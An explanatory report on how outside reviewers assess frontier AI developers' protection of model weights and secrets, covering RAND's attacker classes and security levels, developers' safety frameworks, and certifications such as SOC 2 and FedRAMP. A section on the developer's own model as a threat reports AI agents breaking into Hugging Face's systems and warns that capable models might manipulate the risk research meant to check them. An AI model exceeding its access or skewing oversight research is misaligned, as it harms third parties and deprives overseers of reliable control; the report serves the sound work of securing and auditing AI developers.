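# Independent assessment of AI developers' security controls, and how far it is standardised

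## What an outside review of an AI developer's security is

In an outside review of an AI developer's security, people who do not work for the developer examine how well it protects its models, data and computer systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. "Developer" here means a company that trains frontier AI models, those at or near the best available. Most such companies sell access to their models over the internet and keep the models on machines they control. Customers, governments and the public therefore depend on defences they cannot see, and an outside reviewer examines those defences on their behalf.

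In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent scrutiny of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that firms routinely open confidential material to financial auditors, potential acquirers and hired security testers. The harder question is whether reviewers of AI developers work to the same requirements, and whether two competent reviewers would reach the same conclusion about the same company.

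### What a developer has to guard

The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, get the most attention of any asset. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as "the crown jewels of an AI developer's work", because they are the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

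Training methods and code record how the company built its current model and how it plans to build the next one, so they stay useful to a thief for longer than any single set of weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers, and there are probably many cases that the public does not know about.

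A developer also holds training data and its customers' prompts, files and account details. The last asset is access to models that the developer has not released, or has released only to chosen partners. This access is easy to overlook because it consists of accounts, passwords and keys rather than files.

Some of an AI developer's data is held by other companies. Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, handles data from several developers. In 2026 it suffered a breach in which hackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A review limited to the developers' own networks would not have covered Mercor.

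### Theft, tampering and unauthorised use

These are different harms, and a defence against one may do little about the others.

Stealing model weights means copying them. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall the copy. The thief also escapes the controls the developer places around the model, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, and the power to close an account.

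Someone can tamper with a model without stealing anything, by altering the weights, training data or code that the company goes on using. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protective measures, lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the consequences of altered or stolen weights. Controls against copying files out of the company would not stop an employee who has permission to change them. To detect such changes, a company needs records of who changed what, and a way to compare the model in service with the version it approved.

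In unauthorised use, an outsider runs the model on the developer's own machines without permission. The developer can end this by shutting off access, so it is less lasting than theft, though the outsider may do a lot with the model first. A recent case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which the company gave only to a small group of large firms in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, members of a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement. They used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, along with information from the Mercor leak. Tom's Hardware adds that the leak had shown them how Anthropic named its earlier models, and they used this to guess the new model's online location.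 They reportedly used Mythos to build simple websites.

In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had detected no compromise of its own systems. The details about the group come from Bloomberg's source, so they warrant some caution. These accounts describe people using a model, and none describes anyone copying its weights. A review could have correctly found that the weight files were fully secure and still have missed this kind of access.

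Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make the same distinctions in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their taxonomy for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, lists model theft, model manipulation and credential compromise as three of seven separate risks. It describes what can go wrong when a developer gives outside testers access, and a reviewer with access is likewise one more party who could leak or lose that access.

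### The working vocabulary

A control is a technical, physical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives examples in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices. Under "least privilege", each person and program gets only the access the job requires. Under quorum-based access, two or more administrators must act together to carry out a security-critical operation. Other controls include encrypting stored model weights and requiring that weights stay on secure servers and off laptops.

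Criteria are the written requirements against which a reviewer judges controls. If a criterion is loosely worded, two reviewers can both apply it correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a criterion requires the developer to restrict access to the model weights to authorised personnel, and the developer has authorised 400 people. One reviewer might pass the company because nobody outside the list can get in, while another might fail it because they doubt that 400 people need access. Setting a maximum number of people, or requiring a written reason for each one, would make the reviewers more likely to agree.

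A review's scope is the systems, sites, people and period it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which a reviewer examines the best-known product and misses riskier things elsewhere, such as internal research models, preview versions for partners, or weights the developer has moved to a data centre under a customer's control. Findings about that product, though accurate, can't be applied to the whole company.

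An assessor is the person or organisation outside the developer that examines its controls. In a self-assessment, the developer's own staff examine them. This can be thorough, and the staff know the systems better than any outsider, but the company is judging its own work. A customer, such as a bank, might carry out its own review before buying access to a model. The bank has strong reason to be strict about its own data but less reason to ask about the model's weights. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the developer nor a buyer, although the developer may well pay for the assessment.

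Several further terms describe what an assessor does or hands over. People often use them loosely, as though they were interchangeable.

| Term | Who does the work | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own staff | The company's account of its own controls |
| Customer's review | A buyer or prospective buyer, often by questionnaire | An answer to that buyer's concerns, usually private |
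| Third-party assessment | An outsider who is neither developer nor buyer | Findings, in whatever form the two sides agreed |
| Audit | A qualified party working systematically from evidence | Assurance that claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard |
| Attestation | An independent accounting firm, as in a SOC 2 report | A signed opinion on whether the company's statement about its controls is fair |
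| Certification | A certification body, as with ISO/IEC 27001 | A formal statement that the organisation meets a published standard |
| Penetration test | Testers with permission to break in | Weaknesses, and the routes by which the testers reached them |

The rows overlap. An audit is a demanding kind of assessment and can produce an attestation or a certificate. A penetration test is a method that an assessor may use in an audit or a company may buy on its own. The Forum's brief lists internal security reviews, penetration tests, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and regular assessments of controls as separate activities, and recommends independent auditing even where no rule requires it.

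Brundage and colleagues also distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as "two people must approve every export of weights". Evaluation means measuring or characterising something, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. A reviewer who only verifies depends on the developer having made claims worth checking, so a company that has promised only to take security seriously can pass.

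### A security review is not a model evaluation

A security review examines the company that holds an AI model. It differs from a model evaluation, in which testers find out what the model can do, for example whether it can help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and how easily a user can get round its refusals. Outsiders now test models fairly often but mostly have not checked the developers' security, although reports of the tests can easily give the impression that they have.

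The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Hurel and colleagues define a third-party evaluation of a model as covering its capabilities, its safety properties or its "security posture", and in that setting a "security test" may be an attempt to trick the model into answering a forbidden question. That use of the word is reasonable, but such a test does not examine who can get into the developer's server room.

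A developer might give outside testers several weeks with a new model. They try thousands of prompts with its safeguards on and off, and publish careful results showing that the model could give real help to a criminal but that the safeguards block nearly all such requests. The testers work entirely through the company's programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to the model. The API has proper logins, request limits and monitoring for abuse. Behind it, the model's weights are in a storage system that several hundred employees and a few contractors can read and copy. The testers do not examine that system because nobody has asked them to.

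Brundage and colleagues use the term "boundary mismatch" for cases where a developer has strong security around its product but weak security around its trade secrets. If an attacker copies the model's weights, the copy runs without the safeguards, so the testers' findings about those safeguards no longer apply to it. Their findings about the model's capabilities still apply to the copy.

Model evaluations and security reviews are connected. METR, a non-profit that itself tests AI models, compared developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It reports that developers commit to protecting weights against more sophisticated adversaries as models become more capable. Under such a policy, the result of a model evaluation can trigger a duty to strengthen security, but more testing of the model will not show whether the company has done so.

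The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), the main industry document on outside assessment, describes three functions an outside assessor can serve. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, examining its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from its results. In robustness work, the assessor uses independent methods, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Hurel and colleagues (2026) repeat this scheme.

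The Forum's three kinds of outside assessment carry over to security quite well. An outsider can confirm an internal review of controls, attack the network by methods of its own choosing, or supplement the company's own work. Public claims of supplementation deserve some suspicion, because the Forum describes it as less about evaluating claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity. A company that says it has "worked with external experts" may therefore have had help without anybody vouching for the result.

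The Forum, which speaks for the companies under assessment, covers the assessment of what models can do and of the measures that limit the danger. It excludes broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance assessments. It presents its material as current and emerging practice rather than prescribed standards, since those "do not exist at this time", and concedes that the lack of technical standards for capability evaluations makes results hard to compare. General security standards do exist, and they are old and widely used. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security auditing, including SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, as mature, and some leading developers pay for it. They find outside review of the parts specific to AI, above all the protection of weights, far less developed.

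### Why publication cannot replace review

If a developer published a full account of its defences, outsiders could assess them, but much of the account would also be useful to an attacker. It would include a map of the internal network, the names of the people who can approve a copy of the weights, and a list of weaknesses that testers have found and engineers have not yet repaired. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are "legitimately confidential".

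Secrecy is one reason for an outside review. The other is that even a complete account of a developer's security would need an expert reader. For example, many companies can truthfully offer the reassurance that they encrypt their model weights. But a model ordinarily has to be decrypted in a machine's memory before it can answer a question, so the protection depends on which machines can obtain the key, who can log in to those machines, and whether anyone would notice an unusual request. A lay reader would not know to ask about these things.

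Secrecy also suits a company with poor security. Brundage and colleagues partly share this concern, and think legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining how little developers disclose about outside assessments. They propose that the assessor read everything and publish a conclusion with the sensitive parts removed, while the board and in some cases a regulator receive the full report. The assessor can also say whether the redactions were reasonable. METR did this for an Anthropic risk report after reading an unredacted version, though that report covered the risk of sabotage by a model, not the company's defences against intruders.

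Publishing commitments is still useful because it gives an assessor something definite to check. But people who could not judge the developer's security themselves must now decide whether to trust the assessor.

### The four questions

Any assessment of a developer's security, whatever its name, has to answer four questions.

- **Protected against whom?** Locks that stop a bored teenager will not stop an intelligence service. RAND has proposed a scale of security levels for this purpose, and without some such target the word "secure" has no definite meaning.
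- **Judged by which criteria?** An assessor can hold a company to its own policies, to the law or to good practice in the industry. The same company, on the same day, may pass by one and fail by another.
- **Shown by what evidence?** A written policy shows what the company intends. System settings and access records show more about what it does, and an attempted break-in shows something else again.
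- **Vouched for by whom?** The assessor's skill, access and independence all bear on how far to believe the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to express that confidence on a common scale.

A statement that "an independent firm has reviewed our security" partly answers the last question and leaves the other three open. Two assessors can also differ on these questions. Brundage and colleagues use the statistical term inter-rater reliability for the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Comparing assessors' conclusions is meaningful only if they assume the same attacker and use the same criteria. If one has assessed a developer's defences against ordinary criminals and the other against a foreign state, they can disagree completely without either having made a mistake.

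## Deciding what must be protected, and from whom

An assessor cannot check whether a developer's security "meets its needs" until somebody has written those needs down. That written statement has to name the assets to protect and the attackers to stop, and state how sure the company wants to be of stopping them. Several developers take their vocabulary for this from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes and matches each with a level of protection.

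RAND limited that work to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. The scheme leaves out tampering and the misuse of legitimate access, so it does not cover a case like the Claude Mythos breach.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), describe operations rather than organisations. The same intelligence agency might mount a routine operation against one company and a far larger one against another. Each class is defined by the money, skill, staff, existing access and technical infrastructure available to an operation, and includes everything available to the classes below it.

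- **OC1, amateurs.** Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who try the same attack on everybody without choosing a target.
- **OC2, opportunistic professionals.** Skilled individuals making a moderate effort, or capable groups for whom the target is a low priority.
- **OC3, crime syndicates and insiders.** Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
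- **OC4, leading state groups at their ordinary work.** Institutions that can carry out operations of this size more than 100 times a year.
- **OC5, the top priorities of the most capable states.** A handful of operations, with dedicated teams that tailor their research to a single target.

National spending gives some idea of the resources available to the most capable attackers. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and a further $2.6 billion to training, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million. Most state-grade intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and RAND collected many examples of states using techniques years or decades before anybody else found them.

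A single scale inevitably groups different kinds of attacker together, most obviously in OC3. That class includes both an angry engineer with a valid badge and a criminal gang abroad, though stopping them requires different defences. RAND grouped them because stopping either costs about the same, and its recommendations for the class combine the measures against both.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

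RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or routes an attacker could use to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten and less secure copy. One covers attacks specific to AI, such as querying a model until there are enough answers to train an imitation. The other four cover eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Some attacks are cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

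RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue with one another. Each published score roughly reflects the centre of the experts' opinions rather than a calculated average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

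Each score is a rough likelihood that a single operation using that vector, by the most capable kind of attacker in its class, would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means making real progress towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. The score also allows for whether the attacker would be willing to bear the cost and risk. Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. If one attempt had a 10 per cent chance, twenty independent attempts would have about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

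RAND turned the scores into requirements by assigning each measure against a vector to the lowest security level whose class of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore them. RAND then adjusted the results with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

### Five levels of protection

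The resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multifactor login, a log of access to sensitive assets, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | OC3 | Staff use the weights through interfaces that make copying hard; a programme against insider threats |
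| SL4 | OC4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store; confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it |
| SL5 | OC5 | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet SL2 in full and still have its weights stolen by an employee.

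The definitions also differ in how much confidence they require. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, whereas for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

The levels define the attacker much more clearly than they define what an assessor should accept as a pass. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and says that judging which real systems conform is "challenging and even controversial". It does rule out averaging the results, because extra spending on software security does not make up for a weak door or a bribable supplier when each can be a separate way in.

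### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

RAND chose to focus on weights partly because a company can realistically protect them. Weights for the largest models take up terabytes, so moving them is conspicuous, and most staff who use them do not need to read or copy the whole file. A model's architecture is much smaller, and an engineer can memorise it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to this problem. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, improved algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned the right few ideas could skip years of work.

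The extension keeps the five classes of attacker, lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Insights are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a screen that a visitor can see. Limiting the flow of data out of a server would prevent none of these leaks. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats and other non-cyber routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The class of attacker makes much less difference to whether an indiscreet employee leaks an insight than to whether a conventional attack on weights succeeds.

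Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing people, information and systems so that few individuals know the whole of anything important. ISL1 and ISL2 amount to good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of data and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might have to vet staff to government standards and restrict how its researchers travel and communicate. These restrictions limit the daily exchange of ideas that produces the research, so they probably reduce productivity more than guarding a file does.

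A company may choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. An assessor who reports a single level for the whole company would hide that choice.

### From a model's capability to a security target

Developers use their frontier safety frameworks to decide which of RAND's levels they need, because the levels do not include criteria for choosing one. Under these frameworks, developers test new models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities and strengthen protection when a model reaches one.

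The tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard, a package of security and misuse protections, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet its Critical threshold.

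The three best-known frameworks differ a good deal in what happens next.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a table that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry, but its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The table has no row for cyber capability.

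Anthropic's 2025 text, as METR quotes it, listed the attackers ASL-3 security should stop: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A revision in May 2025 also excluded sophisticated insiders.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the basis of its approach. The framework calls for six groups of practices for models with High capability: threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure development and supply chain, operational security, and auditing and transparency. None of these headings names an attacker to defend against or excludes one, so an assessor would have to get the intended attacker from OpenAI's own threat modelling.

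Models with Critical capability need safeguards during development as well as before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, pointed out that the 2025 framework did not yet specify the response to Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting was under way on 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

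**Google DeepMind** uses RAND's levels most directly. Its previous framework, which METR also quotes, recommended Security Level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, and Level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, replaced it. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that misuse risks now call for "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This implies that the level does not cover operations by leading states, since RAND assigns those to Security Levels 4 and 5.

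| Developer | What a cyber threshold leads to | Attackers in scope | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber row in the current table; ASL-3 applies through other thresholds | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, untargeted state programmes | States that target the company, sophisticated insiders, about ten groups with state-level resources |
| OpenAI | Six groups of practices at High; safeguards during development at Critical | Not given by the six headings | None named in the six headings |
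| Google DeepMind | Security Level 2+ | Opportunistic professionals, insiders, well-resourced non-state attackers | By implication, the operations of leading states |

Security levels with similar numbers can require different protection. Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, while insiders are one of the main concerns of RAND's SL3. "Security level 2" at G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, should make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups, according to the text METR quotes. RAND's SL2 does not aim for that. Meta promises protection against hacking at its highest risk level as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and it's hard to see how an assessor could fail a company on those terms.

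### The developer's own model as a threat

RAND's 2024 list has no entry for a model that acts on its own. Developers have since begun to use their models as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code and running commands, often inside the company. The permissions an agent needs for this work put it in much the same position as an employee with access to sensitive systems, and it may be a better hacker than most employees.

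Anthropic now counts AI systems among the insiders it must watch. Its plan for highly capable models includes logging all critical development work and searching the logs for worrying behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". OpenAI reached a similar position after its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

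An assessor's list of who can reach the weights therefore has to include the accounts that agents use. The assessment has to begin before the model's release, because the model may already be running on the company's network during training. Anthropic expects that highly capable models may do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that they might manipulate that research. An assessor who relies on logs that a model sorted or summarised should at least check some of the raw records.

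Models also strengthen attackers outside the company. RAND's experts disagreed sharply in 2024 over which attackers had "direct access to zero-days at scale", meaning a ready supply of flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used one model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These figures are OpenAI's own, and it limits the model to vetted customers. But if criminals obtained a comparable model, OC3 attackers could become capable of an attack that RAND's experts had assigned only to states.

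### A worked example

Marlow is a fictional developer with 300 staff and security at about SL2. Tests show that its new model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This capability crosses the cyber threshold in Marlow's framework, which requires "security appropriate to the risk", and the company must now decide what that means.

Marlow begins by identifying its assets. The model's weights come first, including the intermediate copies saved during training and a version without safeguards that the testers used. Marlow also has the training methods behind the new skill, the accounts partners will use to access the model, and a list of unrepaired software flaws that the model found in testing. That list is short, easy to copy and immediately useful to a criminal. Marlow then records where each asset is kept. The weights are in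 the training cluster, the research environment, the company's internal tools and its public service, and a partner has asked to run a copy in its own data centre.

Marlow then lists the possible attackers and considers what the model would add to each one's abilities and whether they could plausibly get it. A crime syndicate would gain a supply of unknown flaws that it could not otherwise afford. Sixty employees can read the weight files, and any one of them could be bribed. Both threats belong to OC3. Many state groups would gain as well, and an institution that can run more than 100 operations a year could attack Marlow without considering it a top priority. Marlow therefore includes OC4. It excludes OC5 because it has no realistic way to stop an operation at that level, and its board signs a statement accepting the risk. Marlow also lists the model's own agents, as insiders with unusual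 skill.

The target for the weights is then SL4. Marlow cannot reach it quickly, so it sets SL3 as an interim target, refuses the partner's request for a copy, and immediately starts on the slowest parts of SL4, such as new hardware. It sets ISL3 for the training methods and gives the list of flaws the same protection as the weights. RAND's levels do not cover tampering or misuse of accounts, so Marlow writes separate requirements for those.

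"Security appropriate to the risk" is too vague for an assessor to test. A testable requirement would be that every copy of the weights at named sites have SL3 protection against OC3 attackers, including insiders and agents, by a named date, and SL4 protection later.

Another competent analyst might have stopped at SL3, reasoning that states with good hackers already have enough flaws to exploit and wouldn't mount an OC4 operation against Marlow. RAND's scores don't settle this, because they estimate whether an attacker could succeed with a given method, not how much the attacker would want this model. A developer that followed Google DeepMind's mapping for cyber misuse would aim for Level 2+. The choice between these targets rests on a guess about attackers' intentions and could mean years of extra work for Marlow.

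### How much weight the method can bear

The feasibility scores are based on the judgement of experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND reports that their opinions varied widely on physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence but little on digital attacks, and that they agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2, with some argument over the details of SL3. They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

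So two assessors will probably reach much the same result if they apply SL2, but may well differ if they apply SL4. For example, RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Better data would be hard to find. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases would be too low. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when records showed that attackers of that class had done it. That was sensible, but RAND built the levels through consultation and did not test them by comparing thefts at companies that had adopted the measures with thefts at companies that had not. RAND also warned that feasibility might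 change substantially over time, and the scores are older than models such as Astra.

The other weakness is that the developer usually sets its own target and can change it. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard covers. It said the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but a company with weak defences against a skilled insider would have failed the standard on 13 May and met it on 15 May without changing its controls.

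Developers are also least willing to bind themselves at the top of the scale. When Anthropic introduced the current form of its policy, it said that some protections it had once envisaged for later thresholds would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Google DeepMind's earlier framework recommended Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but added that the whole field must take this on. The argument has some merit, since a state that fails to steal from one developer can try a less careful one, but the most dangerous models are still left with the least definite requirements.

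An assessor who checks only whether a company has met its own target will miss all this. Anthropic acknowledges that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and favours having outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments. Even without such a judgement, an assessor can state in the published conclusion which attackers the target leaves out, who decided to leave them out, and whether the reasons are sound.

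## What general security certificates show about an AI developer

AI developers sell to banks, hospitals and government departments, which ask them for the same proof of security as any other software supplier. The proof usually comes from one of three established schemes: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or FedRAMP. A newer scheme, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI management. None of the four has a scale of attackers like RAND's, and most let the company under review choose much of what the assessor checks.

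### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls at a company that handles other organisations' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can sign the opinion.

The company first chooses which system the report will cover and writes a description of it. The AICPA (2023) allows the criteria to apply to a whole organisation or only part of it, such as a subsidiary or division. The company also chooses from five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ANS (2025), a British technology company, chose its "Managed Service Solution System" and the security category alone. ATPI (2025), a travel company, chose its booking system and the security and availability categories.

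The company then chooses its controls. The criteria in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) describe results to achieve. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, explains that they do not define the controls a company must have. One company might restrict access to a database with hardware keys and two-person approval, while another uses passwords, a code sent to a phone and a yearly review of accounts. Both could meet the same criterion if their auditors think the controls suitable.

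CPA Practice Advisor (2017) distinguishes two types of report. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

If a test shows that a control did not work as described, the auditor records an exception. For example, the auditor might check 25 new accounts and find one that a manager had not approved as required. The auditor qualifies the overall opinion only if the failure is serious enough, after allowing for other controls, that the company did not meet a criterion. People use "clean report" to mean either an unqualified opinion or a report with no exceptions, so it is worth asking which they mean.

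SOC 2 reports are restricted to specified parties who know enough about the company's system and services to understand them, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. Other people usually see only a badge on a website.

The quality of the audits behind these certificates also varies. Dozens of software vendors now promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours, often through networks of small accounting firms. One auditor told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some of these firms are identical except for the client's logo. In 2026 the AICPA told its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' work, to look for this kind of duplication. A reviewer who suspects a problem may compare about five engagements, according to the journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If the firm has used the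 same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* relays a more serious allegation, that a compliance company called Delve fabricated evidence for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this allegation.

For a SOC 2 report to be reliable, the auditor has to fit the tests to the company's actual risks, but this makes reports on different companies harder to compare. Two audit firms that use the same template will agree about almost any company, but their agreement is worthless if neither has looked at those risks.

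### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its security risks. The organisation first sets the boundary of the system, then assesses the risks inside it and decides how to treat each one.

The outcome is a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation considers necessary and gives its reasons. The organisation must justify leaving out any control in Annex A, the standard's reference list. According to ISO27001security, a website that explains the standard, certification requires 14 items of documentation, including the scope, the risk assessment process and the statement of applicability.

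A certification body then audits the organisation. Its auditors check the documents first, then visit to see whether people follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for surveillance audits, which cover part of the system, and do a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

A national accreditation body checks certifiers against another standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1. Certifiers cannot do a client's internal audits, because they would be judging their own work. They must also consider the boundary, the risk assessment and the link between risks and controls. In CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, Steve Watkins, who chairs the relevant British standards committee, argues that these rules give users "a consistent level of confidence" in accredited certificates.

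The rules make certifiers' work more consistent, but certified companies can still have different security controls. An organisation can design its own controls and, according to a passage quoted by ISO27001security, could be certified without using any from Annex A. It also decides how much risk to accept. If a developer rates theft of its model weights by a foreign state as unlikely and accepts the risk, a certifier can question the reasoning, but the standard does not require protection against that attacker.

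### FedRAMP

The US government uses FedRAMP to assess cloud services that hold federal agencies' data, and it sets the requirements itself. Under the older route, Rev5, a service must meet a fixed baseline of controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US standards agency. The baselines for more sensitive services include more controls. Unlike SOC 2 auditors, two FedRAMP assessors examining the same service therefore start with the same list.

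FedRAMP has a newer route, 20x, in which assessors examine "Key Security Indicators", which describe outcomes, and the systems a provider uses to check them. Applications for new Rev5 certifications end on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Automated checks might make assessors' findings more consistent, but outcomes leave more room for judgement than specific controls do. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

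Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Classes B, C and D replace the Low, Moderate and High levels, while Class A is for providers working towards a higher class. The law firm describes the classes as levels of security. But according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, FedRAMP has emphasised that they reflect the scope and depth of the assessment materials. On that reading, the provider of a Class C service has given the government more assessment material than the provider of a Class B service, but the Class C service is not necessarily safer.

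An outside assessor examines each service. FedRAMP historically required an accredited firm called a third-party assessment organisation, and its rules now use the term "independent assessor". FedRAMP asks assessors to find out whether the provider did what it documented and whether this produces the intended results. They have to inspect the working service, because a document cannot prove that a control exists. The provider includes the assessor's summaries in its certification package, and the assessor checks that their meaning has not changed. FedRAMP (2026) makes the provider responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, including anything an assessor supplies.

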